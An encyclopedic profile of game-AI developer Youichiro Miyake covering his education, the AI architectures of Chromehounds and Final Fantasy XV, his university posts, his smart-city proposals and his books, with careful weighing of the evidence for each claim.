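# Youichiro Miyake: education, game-AI work, university posts and books

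## From mathematics and physics to game AI at FromSoftware

Youichiro Miyake (三宅陽一郎) is a Japanese developer and researcher of video game AI. Miyake studied mathematics and physics, joined the game company FromSoftware in 2004, and moved to Square Enix, the publisher of the Final Fantasy series, in 2011. Miyake later also took up university posts.

### Game AI and non-player characters

In Miyake's work, game AI is the software that makes a video game's characters and events respond to the situation and to the player. Much of it runs non-player characters, the opponents, companions and bystanders that the player does not control. For example, it lets a guard notice an intruder, decide to give chase and find a way around a wall.

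Many researchers also use "game AI" in an older sense, for programs that play chess, Go or the Japanese board game shogi. Miyake therefore distinguishes "real-time interactive AI" from these programs in *From Digital Game AI to Smart City*, a bulletin article from the University of Tokyo's Institute of Industrial Science. In the slides *ゲームと人工知能* ("Games and Artificial Intelligence", 2026, under the account name miyayou), Miyake explains that a chess program plays the game from outside, while the AI in a Mario or Zelda title is one of the parts from which the studio builds the game.

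Miyake compares chess with action games most fully in his doctoral thesis, *デジタルゲームにおける人工知能の動的連携モデルとその実装* (roughly, "A Dynamic Cooperative Model of Artificial Intelligence in Digital Games and Its Implementation"). A chessboard has a fixed set of squares, and nothing moves while a player thinks, so a program can search a branching tree of moves and replies for the best move. An action game updates its world 30 or 60 times a second, across a continuous landscape, and a character's body must fit under tables and through gaps. No ready-made tree of positions exists, so the developers must first decide how to describe the world to the software, including which ground a character can walk on and where on a sofa it can sit. The rules of chess also existed before any chess program, whereas a studio usually makes an action game and its AI at the same time.

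Purpose distinguishes the AI inside an action game from a board-game program better than speed or continuous space does. A board-game program tries to win, while the AI inside an action game has to entertain the player and keep the game working. DeepMind's AlphaStar played the real-time strategy game StarCraft II, but it was still an outside player trying to win. Miyake allows for some overlap, since the computation comes close to that of a board-game program when a character plans over several minutes or picks a position to occupy. Much of his early work at FromSoftware falls in that overlap.

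### Three universities and a late doctorate

Miyake came to game AI from outside computer science. Slides by Miyake (2019) for Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, *デジタルゲームの人工知能と数学、プログラミング教育* ("AI in Digital Games, and Mathematics and Programming Education"), trace this path through three universities, with a short note on working method for each.

Miyake studied mathematics at Kyoto University and wrote a graduation thesis on continuous groups. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo. It is continuous when the operations vary smoothly, as rotations of a circle do, since one can turn a circle by any angle. Miyake's note on the Kyoto years reads "paper and pencil, sometimes coding".

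At Osaka University, Miyake changed both subject and method, moving to experimental nuclear physics. Researchers in this field study the atomic nucleus, typically by firing particles at a target and working out what happened from the detectors' readings. Miyake spent about half a year at a high-energy accelerator laboratory for the master's thesis, and describes the Osaka period as writing code to analyze big data relentlessly.

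At the University of Tokyo, Miyake moved to energy engineering, the study of how to produce, convert and supply energy, and combined it with artificial intelligence. His work there consisted of simulations that combined mathematics with AI, and the note gives equal emphasis to mathematics and coding.

Later in the same slides, Miyake generalises from these habits, saying that mathematicians read books and papers for a very long time, while programmers read one paper or a few, write a great deal of code and then lose time to maintaining it. Experimental and computational physicists do both. In Miyake's view, AI staff must know mathematics up to the second year of university. Everyday coding rarely requires all of it, but they need a grounding solid enough to learn whatever mathematics a problem turns out to need. A beginner can learn basic programming in a year of daily practice, but progress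 after that depends on combining it with mathematics or another specialism. These are a recruiter's judgements, presented without data, and they favour people with Miyake's own training.

Published accounts disagree about whether Miyake's doctoral study in Tokyo led to a PhD before he moved into games. The UTokyo-IIS profile says he went through the doctoral course in engineering before starting in games in 2004, and dates his PhD to March 2021. The Pivot Tokyo profile describes the course as "completed all credits" and lists a PhD in engineering separately. Rakuten Today's interview *How AI fulfills gamers' 'fantasy'* says he completed the PhD before moving into games.

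The interview gives the wrong order. Japan's National Diet Library lists Miyake's thesis (2021) as being for a University of Tokyo doctorate in engineering, granted on 4 March 2021. It classes the degree as a *ronbun hakase* (論文博士), which Japanese universities grant for a submitted thesis without requiring completion of their doctoral course. The accounts are therefore consistent if Miyake finished the coursework, left without the degree, worked in the industry for nearly seventeen years and then submitted a thesis about that work.

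The thesis proposes a way for three kinds of software to cooperate while a game runs: character AI, which senses, decides and acts for one character; meta-AI, which monitors the whole game and the player and adjusts events; and spatial AI, which provides information about places. The examiners judged the work new and useful and passed it, according to the University of Tokyo's *審査の結果の要旨* ("Summary of the Examination Result").

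Its evidence includes an experiment with 26 people who had worked on games. Everyone read for five minutes about an older model, in which the part dealing with space only finds routes on request, and then spent twenty minutes writing new ideas for the arcade game Pac-Man. After that, 13 people reread the same text and 13 read about the new model, and all of them wrote for another twenty minutes. Readers of the new text produced seven ideas that combined all three kinds of AI, while the rereaders produced three. The rereaders produced more ideas overall, largely because one wrote 13 and another wrote 14. Miyake concludes that the model changes the quality of game design, but the results support only the narrower claim that a new description of cooperating AIs prompts people to write about them. Nobody built the games or compared how they played.

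### FromSoftware, 2004 to 2011

Miyake gave a scientific reason for choosing games, telling Rakuten Today, "I wanted to create artificial life itself." This meant something with a body and a mind that acts in real time and reacts to its surroundings. Miyake thought that developing individual algorithms would not achieve this and that games looked like the best place to attempt it. Miyake was looking back from the Square Enix years, but the account matches the thesis, which distinguishes a game character from a chess piece by its body and environment.

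Miyake's post at FromSoftware is less clear. The 2019 slides give the company and the years but no job title, and the dated list of posts in his UTokyo-IIS profile begins with Square Enix in April 2011. The profile also uses the title "AI technical director" for a twenty-year career in the industry, without linking it to a particular employer.

Miyake's work on individual games is similarly hard to establish, but the evidence is good for Chromehounds, which FromSoftware released in 2006. Miyake spoke about developing its AI that year at CEDEC, Japan's main conference for game developers, and returned in 2007 with a talk on building character AI. In 2008, Miyake published a paper with Yokoyama and Kitazaki at the Digital Contents Symposium. The thesis draws on both talks and the paper to describe the game. The career highlights listed in Miyake (2023), *Game AI in Game Industry*, include a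 2008 Funai Award from the symposium but don't name the winning work. The talks and paper establish that Miyake worked on the AI of Chromehounds and could explain it in detail, but not which parts were Miyake's alone.

Miyake was at FromSoftware when it released the action role-playing game Demon's Souls in 2009, but without a credit or a description of his work, any part he had in the game is unconfirmed. The games in the 2023 list start in 2012 and include nothing from FromSoftware. Because the list also leaves out Chromehounds, the absence of Demon's Souls isn't evidence that he had no role in it.

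Chromehounds is an online robot combat game. Two teams of up to six machines meet on a field about five kilometres square, and a team wins by destroying the enemy's base or all of its machines within 15 minutes. The base may be at any of three or four sites, and at the start nobody knows which one is real. If no human opponents were available, or a new team wanted practice, the software controlled the six opposing machines.

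When one of those six machines enters the field, the software has a set of strategic goals for it, such as capturing a communications tower, checking a suspected base or attacking an enemy. Each goal has a utility function, a formula that weighs risk against return and calculates a single number from the state of the match and the machine's own firepower, armour and remaining strength. A filter removes goals that do not suit the type of machine (a "defender" never scouts the enemy base), and the software chooses the remaining goal with the highest number.

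If the tower scores highest, the software breaks that goal into smaller ones through four levels, which Miyake labels strategy, tactics, behaviour and operation, until only simple commands to the machine's body are left. The developers chose this technique, hierarchical goal-oriented planning, after watching human players, who also pursued one aim after another. A strategic goal fails if it is not achieved within a time limit of between one and three minutes. The software chooses again when a goal fails or succeeds, or when the battle shifts. If the machine meets an enemy at a corner, the software inserts a 15-second fight and then sends the machine back towards the tower, so that chance encounters do not wipe out long-term goals.

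The developers filled out the set of goals over about a hundred matches against human players, arguing over each match afterwards. Making the individual machines cleverer turned out not to be enough. Six machines with six sensible plans spread across the map, and the human team picked them off one at a time. So the developers added a team AI, which could assign a shared goal, such as an attack on the base, to the machines best placed for it. A machine took the order only if

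*w* × (team's value for the new goal) > (machine's value for its current goal)

where *w* is a weight that changes during the match. It stands at zero in the opening, climbs through the middle and stays at 1.2 towards the end. With invented figures: if the machine values its tower at 60 and the team values the attack at 55, the machine keeps to the tower early on, because zero times 55 is zero. Late in the match the order is worth 66, and the machine joins the attack. The opening thus kept the variety of independent machines, while the finish brought them together in a way that players could read as a will to win.

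Routes depended on a navigation mesh, a map of the ground divided into small polygons. Each of the 80 maps had between 40,000 and 80,000 polygons. To find a route to the tower, the software used A*, a standard search method that first extends the partial route with the lowest total of travel time so far and estimated time remaining. The polygons were labelled by type of ground, and the search took into account that water, snow and sand slowed the machines down, so it found the quickest route rather than the shortest. If a straight line led through a river, the machine would go round by the concrete bridge. Miyake reports that such detours did much to make the machines look intelligent. Polygons under a building were closed to the search until someone destroyed the building.

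The maps were too large to test every pair of polygons, so the developers ran more than 3,000 semi-automatic checks on the routes that machines used most, between bases and towers, and relied on fallbacks for the rest. A machine caught on an obstacle tried another direction, one that had fallen into a valley restarted its goal, and the time limit handled the remaining cases. The fallbacks also helped during matches, because human opponents liked to push machines into valleys.

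None of this was new in principle. The overall design, in which a character senses its surroundings, decides, acts and senses again, came from robotics. Miyake traces its arrival in games to a research group at the MIT Media Lab and to the shooter Halo in 2001. The Chromehounds papers describe a worked example, including its compromises. They are a developer's account, though, and the retelling in the thesis gives no win rates, so readers can't tell how well the AI did against good human teams.

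Fifteen years after Chromehounds was released, Miyake criticized its AI mostly for how it handled space. A machine could travel to a thing, such as a tower, a base or another machine, but could not choose a place for its own advantages, such as a cliff with a view of the enemy's likely path. When choosing between towers, the software measured distance in a straight line, even where the road was much longer. It did not predict what the human team would do next. The team AI also played to win, whereas Miyake would now have it play for an interesting battle. The thesis outlines remedies for each of these problems but does not implement them.

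## Square Enix and the AI of Final Fantasy XV

Miyake joined Square Enix in April 2011 as lead AI researcher, according to his University of Tokyo page. In his 2023 slides, the earliest Square Enix game he lists is the online role-playing game Final Fantasy XIV, for which he was AI technical advisor in 2012. He was then lead AI architect of Final Fantasy XV (2016). His later roles include AI technical director of Kingdom Hearts III (2019) and advisor on automated testing for Final Fantasy VII Remake (2020).

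An older list, in the conference course slides *Game AI techniques from algorithmic approach to machine learning* (Miyake and Manabe, 2018), includes Chromehounds, Demon's Souls and Armored Core V among the games from the FromSoftware years for which Miyake developed AI. Miyake therefore claimed a part in Demon's Souls, though the slides don't describe it.

In March 2020, Square Enix set up a subsidiary called SQUARE ENIX AI & ARTS Alchemy, with Miyake as chief technology officer. Square Enix (2020) announced that May that the subsidiary would bring the group's game AI and computer graphics to other kinds of entertainment. Miyake also became general manager of Square Enix's AI division in January 2022. In June 2023, he said the division had 20 members and the subsidiary had 10.

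### Meta-AI, character AI and navigation AI

Final Fantasy XV is an action role-playing game in which the player travels with three companions across a map tens of kilometres on a side. Fights can start almost anywhere on it, and the companions stay with the player for dozens of hours.

The older way to control a character is a script. Miyake and Manabe illustrate this with an enemy, a rock and a pond. A designer marks two spots and scripts the enemy to circle round if the player is at one and attack if the player is at the other. The enemy looks clever, but the designer worked out the tactic, and it works only at that pond. The alternative is to give the character data about the terrain, a way to calculate which points the player can see, and a choice of aims. It can then move out of the player's sight to hide or into full view to threaten, even at a pond the designer didn't plan for.

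The game divides this work among character AI for each character, meta-AI for the whole game, and navigation AI, which analyses the map's terrain and supplies the other two with locations and paths.

In its summary of a 2018 talk by Miyake, the conference organiser GDC says the aim was to reuse as much as possible across very different tasks while reducing the designers' workload. The trade site Game Developer, reporting on the same talk, listed "animation AI" as the third system. Animation matters in the design, but it belongs to the layers beneath a character's decisions.

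*Game AI General Theory and its Implementation in AAA Digital Game* (Miyake, 2020), published in the transactions of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, presents the three-part split as a general theory for large games, with Final Fantasy XV as the worked example. Miyake's 2021 thesis describes the same game at much greater length and renames navigation AI "spatial AI", a wider term that also covers places that direct the characters near them. For instance, a table with chairs can direct two passing townspeople to sit and talk, and later bring in a third.

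Miyake presents the theory as the product of game developers around the world, and he did not invent its parts. For meta-AI, the 2023 slides rely heavily on the zombie shooter Left 4 Dead. Its "AI Director" sends in enemies until its estimate of the players' tension passes a target, holds the peak for three to five seconds, and then keeps enemies scarce for 30 to 45 seconds. Final Fantasy XV has what Miyake calls a weak meta-AI, which intervenes as little as possible and otherwise lets the characters act on their own.

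### How a character senses, decides, moves and remembers

Like the machines in Chromehounds, each character in Final Fantasy XV senses, decides and acts in a continuous loop. A monster has two fan-shaped fields of view. It quickly identifies targets in the central field, which covers the ground ahead. The outer field reaches further round towards the back, and there the monster takes longer to identify a vague presence as a target. If it detects several opponents, it chooses which one to attack according to its own priorities.

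Each character's memory is a blackboard, a shared store that different parts of the software can read and write. It holds the character's health and equipment, the distance and angle to its target, instructions from the meta-AI and the results of location searches. Some entries are visible at only one level of the character's decision-making, others at every level.

The team put a body layer between the decision-making software and the animation to keep track of whether the character is running, jumping or climbing a ladder. It blocks impossible combinations, such as swinging a sword halfway up a ladder. It also reports changes in the character's state to the decision-making software, such as when a blow makes the character stagger. The software would otherwise continue as if the character's state had not changed.

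### AI Graph

AI Graph is the system that makes the decisions in this loop. It combines two standard techniques.

A state machine consists of states, each with its own action, and conditions for moving between them. A simple guard might have three states: patrol, chase and attack. Seeing the player moves the guard from patrol to chase, and losing sight of the player moves it back. State machines are good for dividing a game into situations but poor for linking movements into a sequence.

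A behaviour tree is a branching diagram that the software reads from the top. At each fork it either picks one branch or runs several in order, and the tips are actions such as "approach" or "leap". Trees produce smooth sequences of movement but represent the character's situation poorly.

AI Graph lets designers nest state machines and behaviour trees inside each other. The guard's "attack" state can contain a behaviour tree, and a point in that tree can contain another state machine. Each level down deals with a smaller problem. When the game runs, the software starts at the top level, and a lower level has to finish before control returns to the one above. In principle the scheme could combine any of seven decision techniques, including the goal-based planning used in Chromehounds, but the team built only state machines and behaviour trees into the tool.

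That tool, the AI Graph Editor, lets a designer draw the graphs with a mouse and type in the numbers. People who weren't programmers could build and adjust characters, which mattered because the game had about 40 kinds of monster, many in several sizes.

The team then extended AI Graph so that meta-AI could direct the characters. Designers could save a graph, reuse it for another character and replace only the parts that differed. They could also interrupt a graph with a short performance. For example, a monster could charge at the player, end the charge at a set distance and return to ordinary fighting.

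The most important extension was the AI mode. Every character has the same top-level state machine, with states such as "go to", "follow", "lead" and "wait". In the normal mode, the character controls itself. Meta-AI only has to select another mode to change its behavior, and the character's own graph determines the details. In a demonstration released before the game, modes alone controlled Carbuncle, a four-legged creature that runs ahead of a boy, stops for him to catch up and runs on.

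The teams ended up using AI Graph in quite different ways:

| Characters | Levels | Construction |
|---|---|---|
| Monsters | 3 | A common state machine, then a table of settings, then behaviour trees |
| Soldiers | 3 | A state machine, then behaviour trees, then a state machine for body movements |
| Companions | 15 | State machines only, with tables for choosing the final actions |

Miyake says the companions' graph is deep because they spend so much time on screen. A monster fights for seconds or minutes and disappears, while a companion has to behave sensibly in battle, in town and in the car until the end of the story. All three companions share one graph, which branches where their personalities differ. Some of its states run at the same time, so one can control running or sword strokes while another controls where the character looks and what he says.

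The table also shows a limit of the design, since the game's most demanding characters did without behaviour trees. They are evidence for layered state machines, not for the combination of state machines and behaviour trees that distinguishes AI Graph. Miyake acknowledges that the graphs also handle tabular information badly. Listing the habits of 40 monsters would have taken an enormous number of branches, so the developers put the habits in tables that the graphs looked up. Readers of a graph therefore could not see that part of the character's behaviour. Replacing parts of saved graphs was also less useful for enemies than planned. The soldier team hardly did it, and the monster team did it only in the body layer, to separate flying monsters from those on the ground.

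### One companion in a fight

Suppose Ignis, one of the companions, is fighting a monster a short distance from the player. He is in the normal mode, so his character AI chooses his attacks while meta-AI monitors the fight. When Ignis needs somewhere to stand, his character AI sends a query to navigation AI, which generates candidate points on the walkable ground, discards the unsuitable ones and scores the rest. One such query might exclude points within 30 degrees of the direction the player is facing and give the highest score to the nearest remaining point at least ten metres away.

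The player's health now falls close to zero. Each companion's character AI detects this and sends meta-AI a request to help. If all three companions ran over, they would look foolish, and nobody would be fighting. Meta-AI therefore rules out companions who are too far away or busy and gives permission to the one least involved in the battle, in this case Ignis.

Navigation AI finds the route. For distances under 100 metres, it first tests whether a straight line to the player is clear. If it isn't, the software runs the same A* search that Chromehounds used and smooths out the zigzags. Ignis's character AI follows the route and heals the player on arrival, while the body layer and the animation system produce the run. Meanwhile, meta-AI has the other two keep fighting and call out something like "Leave it to you!" to Ignis, so the three friends appear to the player to have agreed on who should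 go.

If the player is about to be hit, navigation AI searches for a point between the player and the attacking monster, meta-AI sends a companion there, and the companion's character AI makes him face the monster and fight. Miyake describes these sequences as ways to build the scenes, so the released game may differ in detail.

Meta-AI plays a similar part in conversation. When a companion comes near the player in battle, it can request a line of dialogue, and meta-AI picks a script that suits the time of day, the weather, the enemies and the progress of the story. Meta-AI then identifies the speaker to the other characters, whose own character AI turns their heads. Actors recorded every line in advance, so the software does not generate new speech.

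### Miyake's part and the team's

Miyake is the only author of the 2020 paper, but he built the system with a team. Miyake and Manabe list the game's core AI team in 2015, with Miyake at the head and thirteen colleagues grouped by speciality. Youji Shirakami and Kazuya Shimokawa worked on AI Graph, and Kosuke Takahashi on AI modes. Prasert Prasertvithyakarn and Tatsuhiro Joudan worked on the companions and meta-AI, and Kosuke Namiki and Tomoki Komatsu on monsters. Fabien Gravot, Hendrik Skubch, Ingimar Gudmundsson and Matthew Johnson worked on navigation and simulation. Noriyuki Imamura worked on animation, and Shintaro Minamino on data logging.

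Earlier publications also credit a group. *Game AI Technologies for AAA Game Titles* (三宅, 今村 and colleagues, 2017), which describes the whole system, has fifteen authors, made up of those fourteen people and Takanori Yokoyama. *A Character Decision Making System for FINAL FANTASY XV* (Miyake, Shirakami and colleagues, 2017), the chapter on AI Graph, has eight authors, led by Miyake.

Judging by how the work was divided, Miyake's own contribution was probably the overall architecture, the leadership of the team and the theory he later drew from the project. The AI team explained the three-part model to the game's designers at the start, collected the experiences the designers wanted players to have, and broke each one down into jobs for the three kinds of AI. Separate groups then used the editor to make the monsters, soldiers and companions. Published sources don't show who first thought of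 nesting behaviour trees in state machines, or who wrote which parts of the code.

### How strong the evidence is

The 2020 paper demonstrates that the design works. A large team used it to make a commercial game, and the characters' decisions ran on AI Graph. Most proposed architectures have less evidence behind them. But the claims in the paper's abstract are about what the team built, and don't include a comparison with another system or a test of whether players enjoyed the game more.

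According to the thesis, the game's graphs contain 508,502 nodes, the boxes that designers place and connect. Of these, 5,978 set an AI mode, most often to make a character wait or turn (1,987) or go somewhere (1,582), and only 14 times to lead the player. The team also wrote 135 kinds of query for finding places. These figures show that the connections between the three kinds of AI were used heavily throughout the game, but they don't measure whether this improved the characters.

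Miyake also estimates the savings. Nine modes and 135 queries give 1,215 possible combinations, and he compares the cost of writing a script for each combination with the cost of making the modes and queries separately:

- scripts: 9 × 135 × 30 = 36,450
- modes and queries: 9 × 80 + 135 × 10 = 2,070

On these figures, the new method takes about an eighteenth as much work. However, the per-unit figures of 30, 80 and 10 are assumptions, not records of working hours, and the calculation leaves out the work of building the tools. The comparison also assumes that a studio without the system would have scripted all 1,215 combinations. Many of them would be pointless, since a character only playing a set gesture doesn't need a search for a destination.

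A second estimate covers 5,978 uses of a mode and assumes that scripting each one takes 30 units of work, while calling a ready-made mode takes 5. The resulting ratio of 0.17 is little more than one assumed figure divided by the other. Reuse very probably did save work, because building a mode once and calling it thousands of times takes less work than writing thousands of scripts, but the size of the saving is unknown.

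The society gave Miyake a best paper award, which appears under 2021 in the 2023 slides without the paper's title. The award was probably for the paper on Final Fantasy XV, which the society published in its transactions in March 2020.

### Testing and balancing games with AI

One later line of work at Square Enix used AI to check games rather than to run their characters. It began with Final Fantasy XV, where the team collected play logs on a server and turned them into graphs. The graphs showed, for example, when a recorded conversation never played, which a human tester would struggle to notice. The developers could then look for a mistake in the conditions meant to trigger the conversation.

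Somebody has to play the game to produce logs. Manabe and Miyake later wrote a chapter, *Game Balancing using Genetic Algorithms to Generate Player Agents* (2021), on making artificial players to do this. A genetic algorithm starts with many players whose behaviour depends on different sets of numbers. It has them all play, keeps and mixes the numbers of those that do well, adds small random changes and repeats. If most of the players end up using the same weapon or team, that choice may be too strong, and the designers can weaken it before release.

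In the thesis, Miyake proposes, as future work, bringing this process under the three-part model. Meta-AI would order thousands of characters to play, observe the results and manage their evolution, possibly while the game was running. He writes that learning methods were still rare inside commercial games because they used a lot of computing power and memory and their results were hard to predict.

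## University teaching, professional societies and present position

Miyake is now a professor in the Department of Games and Interactive Arts at Tokyo University of the Arts, according to GameBusiness.jp's *ゲームAI開発者・三宅陽一郎と哲学者ユク・ホイが対談！「AIと哲学」テーマのクロストークが11月5日に開催* (2026), a 6 October announcement of a public talk. The date of his appointment and whether he still has a role at Square Enix are unconfirmed.

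### From Square Enix to an arts university

In June 2025, a GameBusiness.jp headline still listed Miyake at Square Enix. In May 2026, the title page of his slides for a government study group listed only a University of Tokyo post. The arts university appears by 26 August 2026, in *なぜゲームAI開発の知見は受け継がれにくいのか？* ("Why Is Game AI Know-How So Hard to Pass On?"), a report by the journalist 葛西 (2026) on a talk Miyake gave at CEDEC.

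Miyake most likely started in April 2026, when the department opened. The university's plan for the department, from about 2025, reserved one of five senior teaching posts for an engineer from a world-class game company who has an academic background in AI. The plan does not include a name, but few people in Japan fit that description. Part of the planned curriculum is based on spatial AI, the subject of much of Miyake's thesis.

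According to the October announcement, Miyake has worked on the AI of large games at Square Enix and elsewhere, which could describe a past or a continuing job. The arts university's staff rules make it unlikely that he still runs the company's AI division. Professors may take outside work in education and research if the president agrees that it does not interfere with their main duties. This would allow a second university post and perhaps some advising, but hardly a full-time industry job. Until newer evidence appears, "lead AI researcher at Square Enix" is best treated as a former title.

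The department offers a two-year master's degree and has 20 places a year. According to Tokyo University of the Arts' *Department of Games and Interactive Arts*, it grew out of a game course the university had run since 2019, and it treats games as a "new comprehensive art form". Students spend their first half-year on exercises in game design, technology, moving images, social uses of games, and game culture. They then join one teacher's seminar, which has about four students from each year, and make games or interactive works to show to the public.

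Miyake's new students therefore differ from the AI staff he described in 2019, who needed university mathematics. Some will be painters or musicians. According to the plan, game companies can recruit programmers but struggle to find people with something to express, so engineers will help the students with the technical work. The students must still learn how the technology works, including some programming and geometry.

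### Posts at other universities

Miyake had been teaching for years before this move. The UTokyo-IIS profile gives dates for the main posts:

| Institution | Post | Start | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rikkyo University, Graduate School of Artificial Intelligence and Science | Project professor | April 2020 | No known end date |
| University of Tokyo, Institute of Industrial Science | Research fellow, then project professor | April 2022, then October 2022 | Project professor in May 2026 |
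| Kyushu University | Visiting professor | Unknown | Unclear |
| RIKEN, a national research institute | Visiting researcher | Unknown | Unclear |

"Project professor" translates 特任教授, a fixed-term professorship that people often hold beside another job. Some English profiles use "specially appointed professor" instead. Such a post let Miyake teach at two universities from late 2022 while managing an AI division at Square Enix. A visiting professor usually has looser ties to the university and is not on its permanent staff.

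The two visiting posts are hard to date. Pivot Tokyo's profile lists the one at Kyushu and another at a University of Tokyo research centre for advanced science and technology, but omits the RIKEN post. Neither this profile nor the UTokyo-IIS one is dated, so the omission doesn't show that the RIKEN post has ended.

### Teaching game AI at Rikkyo

Miyake gave the CEDEC talk in August 2026 with Kuwahara, a graduate student at Rikkyo. 葛西 reports that Miyake began by saying that many Japanese university laboratories study Go or shogi, but very few can study the AI of video games. He gave three reasons. Few people, even in the industry, have built such AI, so few can teach it. Academics long looked down on research into video games. And few games come with source code and development tools that a researcher can change.

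The lack of usable games is perhaps the hardest of these problems to solve. Anyone can write a new shogi program, because the rules are public and short. But to test a new way for guards to search a building, a researcher needs the building, the guards, their animations and the code that connects them, and companies rarely share these. Miyake also notes in his *ゲームと人工知能* slides that academics seldom make games themselves. The slides list 20 projects from 2003 to 2020 that used games or simulators, mostly for machine learning, and Carnegie Mellon is the only university listed. However, the column is headed "company", so Miyake may have left other universities out.

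Miyake joined the graduate school at Rikkyo when it opened in April 2020. A few students a year choose game AI for their research, and he supervises them mostly one to one. They spend the first six months learning to make their own games in Unity or Unreal, two widely used game-development packages, before starting on the AI. They also run a weekly seminar on these tools among themselves and meet on campus once a month.

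This solves the problem of access but has drawbacks. Six months is a quarter of a normal two-year master's degree, and one teacher can supervise only a limited number of students individually. Students also test their ideas in small games of their own, where the difficulties of a production like Final Fantasy XV may never arise.

Some students have worked on software that generates landscapes or explores a dungeon whose map changes every time. One project represented a football game's strategies, which involve a great many variables, in a much simpler space where they are easier to compare. Another studied meta-AI that adjusts the difficulty to the player's skill. The idea is older than the term "meta-AI". Miyake's slides include a quote from the designer of the 1983 arcade game Xevious, who explained that it sent stronger enemies against stronger players.

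Miyake posted the slides in July 2026 as a sample of a curriculum. In them he teaches from real designs, and one part uses the original specification of Pac-Man. In the first attack schedule, the four ghosts wait in the corners for seven seconds and then attack together for twenty. The red ghost heads for Pac-Man's square, while the pink one aims three squares in front of his mouth. The cyan ghost heads for the point opposite the red ghost, with Pac-Man in the middle. The orange ghost behaves like the red one at a distance and moves at random when it gets close. Students can see how four short rules lead the ghosts to surround the player, although no ghost has a plan to do so.

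### A dragon with one reward function

For a master's project, Kuwahara used reinforcement learning to train a dragon to fly through three-dimensional space. In this method, the software tries out movements, a formula called the reward function scores each one, and the software gradually learns to choose movements that score higher. Developers would normally write a separate reward function for each style of flight, such as flying straight or rolling. Kuwahara wanted to produce different styles with a single function by changing one of its settings.

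The setting was the load factor, the force on a flying body as a multiple of its weight. Kuwahara compared it to a roller coaster, where passengers feel 1G on a straight stretch and more in a sharp bend. In its simplest form, a reward of this kind would be

reward = −|*n* − *n*\*|

where *n* is the dragon's load factor at that moment and *n*\* is the target. If the target is 1, steady straight flight earns 0, the best possible score, and a hard turn at 2G earns −1. If the target is 2, the scores are reversed and the dragon learns to turn hard. Kuwahara said that the method worked, producing both straight flight and dramatic turns from the same function.

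A designer could then choose a calm or a wild dragon with one number, which is much easier than rewriting a formula and testing what the dragon learns from it. But the load factor determines only how hard the dragon manoeuvres. The dragon can reach 2G by turning left, turning right or pulling up into a loop, so a scene that needs a particular movement would need a further instruction.

Kuwahara also used the task of balancing a pen upright on a moving base to explain why a game developer might want reinforcement learning. A standard engineering method, the linear quadratic regulator, calculates each correction from equations describing the pen's motion, and it balances the pen better by numerical measures. The learned controller wobbles and looks more like a person balancing the pen. That would be a defect in a factory robot arm, but it can be the reason to choose reinforcement learning for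 a game, where the character has to look convincing.

### From game worlds to smart cities

At the University of Tokyo, Miyake works on a different use of game AI. His staff page lists his field as "AI Spatiology" and his keywords as smart cities, the metaverse (a shared virtual world) and digital game AI. A smart city uses sensors and software to manage its services. Miyake proposes running one roughly the way software runs a large game, with the meta-AI, character AI and spatial AI of his thesis working together.

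Much of the work involves describing places so that software can use them. In Miyake's slides, one patch of ground is soil, with a travel cost of 0.5 and full visibility, and another is swamp, with a travel cost of 0.8 and visibility of 0.7. An object's entry records which way it moves, whether a character can lift it or stand on it, and how hard and heavy it is. A lever's entry also includes the action it allows and the result, which is that a door opens. Miyake also gives some places and objects their own software agents, so that a door can help control what happens at it.

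If an earthquake stopped the trains at a large station and several thousand people walked out into the streets, spatial AI would keep an up-to-date record of each place, for example that a bridge is closed, a park has room for 800 more people, and a school can open its gates. Character AI would control individual machines, such as a guide robot at the station exit or an electronic sign at a crossing. Meta-AI would compare the crowd heading for the park with the space left there and have some of the robots and signs direct people to the school. Each robot would get a clear route from spatial AI. A robot that found the street blocked would report it, and meta-AI would change the plan. The exchange resembles the one that sends Ignis to heal the player in Final Fantasy XV.

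The example is invented, and Miyake has not reported building such a system. In the UTokyo-IIS article on smart cities, he calls a city-wide AI that protects residents from natural disasters "my idea" and describes no working version or trial. Rikkyo students have done research on controlling smart-city services, but evacuating a district is a much harder task. The existing evidence comes from games and from the thesis experiment in which people wrote ideas for Pac-Man.

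There are good reasons to doubt that success in a game would carry over to a city. A game's software has the exact position of every character, and the characters obey it, but city sensors miss people, and residents may ignore a sign or follow their neighbours. A bad order after an earthquake could send a crowd towards a fire, while in Final Fantasy XV it only makes a companion look silly. The system would also have to keep working after the earthquake had cut the power and the network.

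Some of this could be tested safely in a virtual copy of a district. That would fit Miyake's research, which his English University of Tokyo profile describes as the technical design of a combined smart city and metaverse. Researchers could compare how long simulated crowds take to reach safety with the three kinds of AI and with ordinary fixed signs, then repeat the comparison with broken sensors and people who don't follow directions. A clear advantage for the AI would justify a small drill with volunteers.

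Miyake also took the idea to a study group of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications on how people should live with digital technology. The slides for the group, from May 2026, are titled "Agent-Based Society" and cover how people will deal with artificial objects and spaces that respond to them.

### Work in professional societies

Miyake has chaired the game AI group of the International Game Developers Association's Japanese chapter since 2006, two years after he entered the industry. This is his longest-running role outside his jobs. The chair leads the group's activities and serves as a common point of contact for developers from rival companies.

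He also sits on the board of the Digital Games Research Association Japan, and the October 2026 announcement still lists him there. He has published in the society's journal, including a 2020 history of meta-AI written with two co-authors. The UTokyo-IIS profile also lists him as a board member of the Society for Art and Science, but gives no start date and doesn't indicate whether he still serves.

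Pivot Tokyo's profile of Miyake lists him as vice-chair and senior editor of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's editorial committee, which plans the society's journal and selects or commissions articles. It also lists him as a member of the steering committee of the Information Processing Society of Japan's game informatics group. According to the profile, his article on Final Fantasy XV won the AI society's best paper award for 2020.

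The AI society's journal now provides some of the material that Miyake described at CEDEC as lacking. In 2019, it published an interview by Miyake and Mirei Takahashi with Toru Iwatani, the creator of Pac-Man, and anyone can download the interview. Miyake also wrote the overview for a set of articles in which developers explained the AI in their own games, including Koei's Nobunaga's Ambition, Capcom's Exoprimal and Bandai Namco's Blue Protocol. Students can read in these articles how the developers solved particular problems, though they still can't change the games' code.

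## Books and public views on AI

Miyake has published more than ten books, by the count in the UTokyo-IIS profile. Some explain how to build game AI. In others, Miyake uses philosophy to ask what an artificial mind would need before it could do anything useful. The main titles are:

| Title | English rendering | Publisher | Year | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 人工知能の作り方 | How to Create Artificial Intelligence | Gijutsu Hyoronsha | 2016 | Methods for building game AI |
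| ゲームAI技術入門 | Introduction to Game AI Technology | Gijutsu Hyoronsha | Probably 2019 | How the AI inside games works, starting with character AI and navigation AI |
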